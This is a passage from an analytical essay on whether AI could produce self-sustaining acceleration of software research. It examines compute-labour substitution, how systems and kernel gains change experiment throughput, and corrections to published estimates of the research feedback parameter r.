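A 1.2x gain adds 9 or 10% in every row except at zero. For a gain of this size, it matters more which input is scarcer today. If developers are mostly short of compute, an m_E of 1.2 could speed up research by nearly 20%, but if they are mostly short of good researchers, it could have almost no effect. Tom Davidson argues that neither shortage is extreme, because developers pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute. The salaries are weaker evidence than they look, since a famous researcher may also help a company attract investors.

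### Davidson's reply

The manufacturing figure appeared earlier in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), which quotes Epoch AI using it to suggest that AI labour alone couldn't speed up software progress for long. Davidson calculates that, under this figure, unlimited AI labour on fixed compute would make progress only about six times as fast as today. He finds a limit below 10x implausible, since abundant labour could optimise all the code, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. He prefers a σ between about 0.83 and 1, and even at 0.83 the limit is about 32x.

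One commenter on the essay objected that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. The commenter argued that if the two were strong complements, labour should be a severe bottleneck by now. Another commenter replied that compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and that the ratio of compute to labour can shift a lot when prices change that much, even if the two are fairly poor substitutes. This is why σ was measured from prices.

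Davidson's reply to Whitfill and Wu questions whether the number of experiments is fixed at all. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. In the notation above, S then multiplies both E and K:

growth rate of S = c × F(S × E, S × K)^λ × S^(−β)

F combines experiments and labour into research effort, and doubling both doubles F, whatever the value of σ. S therefore factors out, which makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Compute no longer sets a ceiling, even if experiments and labour are perfect complements. This derivation leaves out human labour, so it applies only once AI does all the research.

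Whitfill and Wu accepted the point, on the condition that the same improvements make both experiments and AI labour cheaper. The point also exposed a mistake in their main estimate. If better algorithms make each unit of compute do more research, the effective price of compute fell faster than GPU rental rates. When they corrected for this by assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). They describe their conclusions as qualitatively unchanged, but σ is now below 1, which makes compute and labour mild complements rather than strong substitutes. The corrected figure falls within Davidson's range, though the data are too poor to settle much. The eight-month figure counts FLOP, so the correction still leaves out kernel gains, but these are small compared with a decade of doublings every eight months.

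### Kernels and learning algorithms

Davidson's reply works best for a general kernel gain. If new code doubles useful work per chip-hour everywhere, each experiment and each AI researcher takes half as much chip time to run. The models don't have to change, so m_E and m_K are both exactly 2.

Many kernels are less general than this. AI researchers spend much of their time generating text, which has different bottlenecks from training and most experiments. A kernel that helps only text generation raises m_K but leaves m_E at 1. Research then speeds up by the smaller amounts in the table, and if σ is below 1, fixed compute again caps the speedup.

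A better learning algorithm can reduce the FLOP needed for the final run without reducing the FLOP needed for experiments. An experiment that tests a new optimizer for 10 billion tokens uses the same FLOP after someone finds better training data. Other algorithms help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale. After three years at those rates, the final run would need about 16 times less compute, and a small experiment only about 3.4 times less.

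Gains in learning algorithms are also less closely tied to AI labour. According to Forethought, a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. A fourfold cut in training FLOP may come from halving both the parameters and the training tokens, and only the cut in parameters reduces the compute needed to run the model.

A better learning algorithm sometimes reduces the compute that experiments need by its full efficiency gain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, every experiment is an attempt to reach the same loss, so each record shortens later attempts.

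### Near-frontier experiments

Sceptics can reply to Davidson that only experiments close to the size of the final run count. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms can't increase the number of these experiments, because they raise effective compute for research and for training in the same proportion. The same is true of kernels. If an experiment must use 1% as many FLOP as the final run, and the developer uses a 1.2x gain to enlarge the final run, each experiment has to grow by 1.2x too. The chips can then run only as many experiments as before, so the whole gain goes into training compute. On this view, a kernel that speeds up only the final run would leave the developer with a sixth fewer experiments, because they would have to grow with the run without getting any faster.

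Developers can avoid this by keeping the final run at the same number of FLOP. They can then run 1.2 times as many near-frontier experiments, but they give up the 29-day training gain. If the number of near-frontier experiments limits research, a developer can use a general systems gain to train a bigger model or to speed up research, but can't get the full benefit of both.

Davidson doubts that experiments near the scale of the largest training runs are what limits algorithmic progress. He argues in his essay on compute bottlenecks that the world can run far fewer of them than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but it is weaker for a single company. A commenter noted that a developer whose budget rises from $1 million to $100 million per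 model can still use half its compute for 500 experiments at 0.1% of full scale. Davidson replied that developers have probably enlarged their biggest runs faster than their supply of compute, but he wasn't confident of this.

### Small experiments and waiting time

Even if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, those experiments may not benefit from kernels written for large runs. Small models use smaller matrices and fewer chips, so they have different bottlenecks. For example, better communication between thousands of GPUs doesn't help an experiment that runs on eight. In the FP8 tests described earlier, the smaller models gained about half as much speed as the larger ones, so a developer that measured the gain on a large model and applied it to small experiments would overestimate m_E.

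Experiments also change constantly. A new kind of attention may have no fast kernel, and researchers may reject it for running slowly before anyone writes one. An AI system that can write a decent kernel in an hour could help a lot here, even if it can't improve the main training code. But the kernel has to be ready quickly, because saving one hour on a six-hour experiment doesn't justify waiting two days.

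Waiting time matters in its own right, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, reports as a main finding that the time experiments take would limit progress even with abundant AI labour. A faster kernel reduces waiting time more than extra chips do. If an experiment takes 12 days, a 1.2x speed-up delivers the result two days sooner. Buying 20% more chips lets the developer run six experiments at once instead of five, but each may still take 12 days.

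A gain in throughput can even make each AI researcher slower. A server can often produce more text in total by handling more requests together, but each request then takes longer. Davidson and Houlden's rough estimate, which gave the exponents above, is that making AI researchers think 30 times faster speeds up progress by 5.5x, while running 30 times as many copies speeds it up by 2.8x. By the same formula, a 1.2x gain speeds up research by 9.5% if the developer uses it to make each AI researcher faster, and by 5.6% if the developer runs more of them instead.

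## How does the counting change estimates of the feedback parameter?

Adding systems gains to measured software progress raises the feedback parameter r by about a tenth, for example from 1.2 to 1.32. This increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the published estimates, and it lasts only while chips have idle time to recover. The newest calibration of the feedback loop puts AI's contribution to research well below what self-sustaining acceleration would need, and the increase is too small to make up the difference.

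### Why the threshold is 1

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The threshold comes from Jones's formula, written here for the growth rate of software efficiency S:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort and θ is a constant. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If R and S both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. This gives a way to estimate r from two trends:

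r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats research effort R as software efficiency S multiplied by the compute that runs the AI. Because that compute is fixed, R is proportional to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1.

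In this argument, S has to be the amount of research that fixed chips can do. A kernel that makes AI researchers generate text faster raises S directly, while a better training algorithm raises S only through its effect on the models that the developer then runs. Most estimates of r use some other measure of S.

Progress can still be fast when r is just below the threshold. In an example by Eth and Davidson of Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

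### The published estimates

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change. The researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured research input by the number of tests. For the other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject.

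| Field | Measure of output | r | Would faster code on the same chips raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Equivalent computing time | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Yes |
| Computer vision | Training FLOP | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Only by mistake, where researchers inferred FLOP from chip-hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training experience needed | 1.6 | No |
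| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Running time | 3.5 | Yes |
| Linear programming solvers | Running time | 1.1 | Yes |

Chess engines play against a clock, so a change that only speeds up the code makes Stockfish stronger and counts as progress. The three time-based estimates include both the lowest and the highest value in the table, so the choice between FLOP and time doesn't explain why the estimates differ between fields. For comparison, Epoch AI puts r for the whole US economy at about 0.25.

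Davidson and Houlden, in their paper for Forethought, started from the vision estimate and adjusted it to describe a world where AI does all the research on fixed compute:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
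| Researchers can no longer pick easy ideas at each new scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

They take 1.2 as the median for r and allow values from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% probability that r is above 1.

Several of these steps are guesses, and some, such as the cut from 4 to 3, matter far more than systems gains. Davidson and Houlden's equations give labour and experiments equal weight. If both inputs grew equally fast in the historical data, labour accounts for only half of the measured return, and r should fall from 4 to 2. The later steps would then bring it to about 0.8, below the threshold. They chose a smaller cut partly because they think the most important experiments are those near the size of the largest training run, and the number of those hasn't grown.

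The factor of 9/16 is more closely connected to systems work. It is the ratio of Epoch's nine-month doubling time for vision to OpenAI's 16 months, and Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware. But some of the difference may come from rising utilization that was inadvertently included in the vision study's FLOP figures. If so, the adjustment removes some gains that a developer can make on fixed hardware.

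### The mismatch between input and output

A company's headcount includes the engineers who write kernels. If an analyst uses that headcount as the input and measures output per FLOP, the engineers' work is counted in the input but not in the measured gains, so r is too low as an estimate for all software.

To fix this, the analyst has to add the engineers' gains to the output. Removing the engineers from the headcount doesn't work, because r compares growth rates and stays the same as long as their number grows as fast as everyone else's.

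Reported utilization has roughly doubled since GPT-3 in 2020, which is about 1.12x a year over six years. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, total software progress is 3 × 1.12 = 3.36x. Growth rates add up in logarithms, so:

corrected r = 1.2 × ln(3.36) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.32

If Davidson and Houlden's whole range for r moves up in the same proportion, the probability that r exceeds 1 rises from 58% to 63%.

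The rate of 1.12x is probably too high for recent years, since most of the gain came by 2022. With no systems gains, r stays at 1.2. Whitfill's estimate for GPT-2, which implies systems gains of 17x to 26x in seven years, would raise r to between 1.6 and 1.7. But most of those gains can't be repeated, so they are weak evidence of what a well-run developer can still achieve.

The counterfactual baseline would also overestimate r. Counting a 1.5x repair every year, as in the earlier example of a growing cluster, would raise r to about 1.6, but a cluster of fixed size wouldn't keep creating losses to repair.

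A systems gain and an algorithmic gain of the same size also differ in value. Davidson and Houlden value a doubling of training efficiency at two doublings of the number of AI researchers. If faster kernels double the training FLOP instead, the developer will usually train a model with about 1.4 times as many parameters, and each copy will take more compute to run. That reduces the value to about 1.5 doublings. If the kernels also double the speed at which the model generates text, the value rises to about 2.5. Over this range the corrected r is between about 1.29 and 1.35, so the simple calculation is close enough.

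Eth and Davidson have already made part of this correction. They raise their estimate of r by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply with better training, including systems gains such as quantization. They double it again for new capabilities, then reduce it to account for fixed hardware, and end with a range of 0.5 to 2. Adjusting that range for inference kernels could count some systems gains twice.

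### Systems gains run out

The main argument against using 1.32 in a forecast is that the part from systems efficiency can't keep growing for long. At 40% utilization, a 2.5x gain is still available, which is 1.3 doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software as a whole can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, so the remaining systems gain is 2 to 7% of that total.

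How long systems gains raise r depends on how quickly AI systems find them. Systems work supplies about 9% of progress (1.12x out of 3.36x), and at that rate the 1.3 doublings would last while software as a whole doubled about 14 times. AI may well find them sooner, because speed is easy to test. If AI systems used up all 1.3 doublings during the first five doublings of software, r would be about 1.6 for that period and then fall back to 1.2. Either way, the gains stop once the chips do 2.5 times as much useful work.

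Systems gains could temporarily raise r above the threshold, but the effect would be modest. Suppose r is 0.95 when output is measured per FLOP and 1.05 when systems gains are included. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their middle value for duplicated work, the doubling time after 14 doublings is 13% shorter if r is 1.05 and 17% longer if r is 0.95. Once the systems gains ran out, r would return to 0.95 and progress would start to slow. This calculation also leaves out the fall in r as algorithms approach their own limits.

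Measured historical gains may understate what systems engineers could achieve if the stock of chips stopped growing. Much of their work today only prevents utilization from falling as clusters grow. With a fixed stock of chips, these engineers, or the AI systems that had replaced them, could raise utilization or work on learning algorithms instead.

Nobody has measured how much research labour goes into keeping utilization from falling, so this argument rests on reasoning rather than evidence. If it takes a quarter of all research labour, moving that quarter to algorithms would increase the labour working on them by a third, which would speed up progress by about 9% on Davidson and Houlden's middle values. This would be a one-time increase in the pace of progress and wouldn't change r, which depends on how returns change as research continues.

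The reply also assumes that maintaining utilization takes little work when the hardware is fixed. But entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun seem to have needed new kernels just to keep utilization steady on unchanging hardware. Each new learning algorithm can introduce operations that existing kernels handle badly, so some of this work would continue even if the chips stayed the same.

### The gap between 15% and 9%

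Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking how much research productivity has to rise each time AI becomes more capable. They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The first factor is r, defined here as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so r equals 1. The third factor is the slope of Epoch's capability index against the logarithm of training compute, which is 6.5. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

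To estimate the actual value roughly, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and they use Anthropic staff's self-reported fourfold productivity gain for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

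The published return of 1 leaves systems gains out of both sides of the ratio. Efficiency is measured per FLOP, and growth in experiment compute is based on the supply of chips, which doesn't depend on how well developers use them. The table shows how the return changes if systems gains of 1.12x a year are counted on one side or both. Experiments have a weight of 0.6 in research effort, roughly the value implied by spending data.

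| Experiment compute measured in | Efficiency measured per | Return to research | Productivity rise needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at peak speed | FLOP (as published) | 1.00 | 15.4% |
| Useful FLOP | FLOP | 0.94 | 16.3% |
| Chips at peak speed | Chip-hour | 1.10 | 13.9% |
| Useful FLOP | Chip-hour | 1.04 | 14.8% |

The second row uses the FLOP split consistently, and the third uses the hardware split. For a forecast on fixed chips, the third is the better choice, and it lowers the requirement from 15.4% to 13.9%. In the second row, the same kernels lower r because the analyst treats them as extra research input that produced no extra algorithmic progress.

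None of these changes lowers the requirement close to 9%. To reach 9%, systems efficiency would have to improve by about 2.3x every year on top of the 3x from algorithms. At that rate, a developer training at 40% utilization would reach 100% in about 13 months. Even Whitfill's historical rate would lower the requirement only to about 11%.

Unlike the choice of how to count kernels, the choice between two published rates of algorithmic progress can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates that cover post-training as well as initial training. The estimate of 3.5x a year would lower the requirement to 13.5%. Epoch's best guess of 10x a year would lower it to 7.3%, and the estimate of 9% would then be high enough.

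Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows what share of research spending this inference represents. If it were 5%, and the other inputs kept tripling every year, research effort would have been growing about 4.5-fold a year. The requirement would then be 21% with algorithmic progress at 3x, or 10% at 10x.

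The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the fourfold figure. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would mean 2 to 4% per point. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, so a recent figure could be higher than the average. Nobody has published a recent figure.

The factor of 6.5 is another weakness, though less of one for kernels. It describes the effect of more training compute, which a faster training kernel provides directly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect, which is doubtful if many of them help mainly at large scale.

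### Can historical data identify r at all?

A more basic objection to all these corrections is that the data may be too poor to estimate r at all. The formula has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so an analyst needs to know software efficiency on at least four dates, and more if progress is uneven. For computer vision and most other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single growth rate. They combined it with prior assumptions about plausible values, so the result partly reflects those assumptions.

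The research input is just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could measure research on chess engines by counting only the people working on the leading engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow measure usually grows much faster. If software and the narrow group both double every year and the wider group doubles every two years, r is 1 by the narrow measure and 2 by the wider one. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort significantly improves the formula's fit, in which case the data can't rule out that λ is zero, meaning that extra research makes no difference.

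A correction from 1.2 to 1.32 is small compared with the uncertainty in r. It is less than the standard error of the chess estimate, the best one available, and a small fraction of the range for computer vision. The reason to make it is that it removes a known bias, but it leaves r almost as uncertain as before.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then measure how much progress each team makes. This would show directly how far one input can replace the other. It would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper versions. One is to use AI agents in place of people. The other is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be quick to collect, but they would be guesses about situations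 the managers haven't experienced.

They also want a randomized trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, which would replace the self-reported figure behind the 9%. For the other terms, they ask developers to publish the training compute of recent models, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and inference, and algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

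A short trial of labour and compute would mainly measure how research responds to more effort now. It wouldn't show how quickly ideas get harder to find, which r also depends on. AI agents could help measure this because an experimenter can start them from earlier code. The same agents could work on NanoGPT speedrun code from 2024, 2025 and 2026 with the same budget for each, and the increase in effort needed for each further 1% improvement would give an estimate of β on fixed hardware. The experimenter would need agents that hadn't learned the later records in training, because agents that had would reproduce them. Recording both FLOP and running time for each solution would give one estimate of r for learning algorithms and another that includes systems work.
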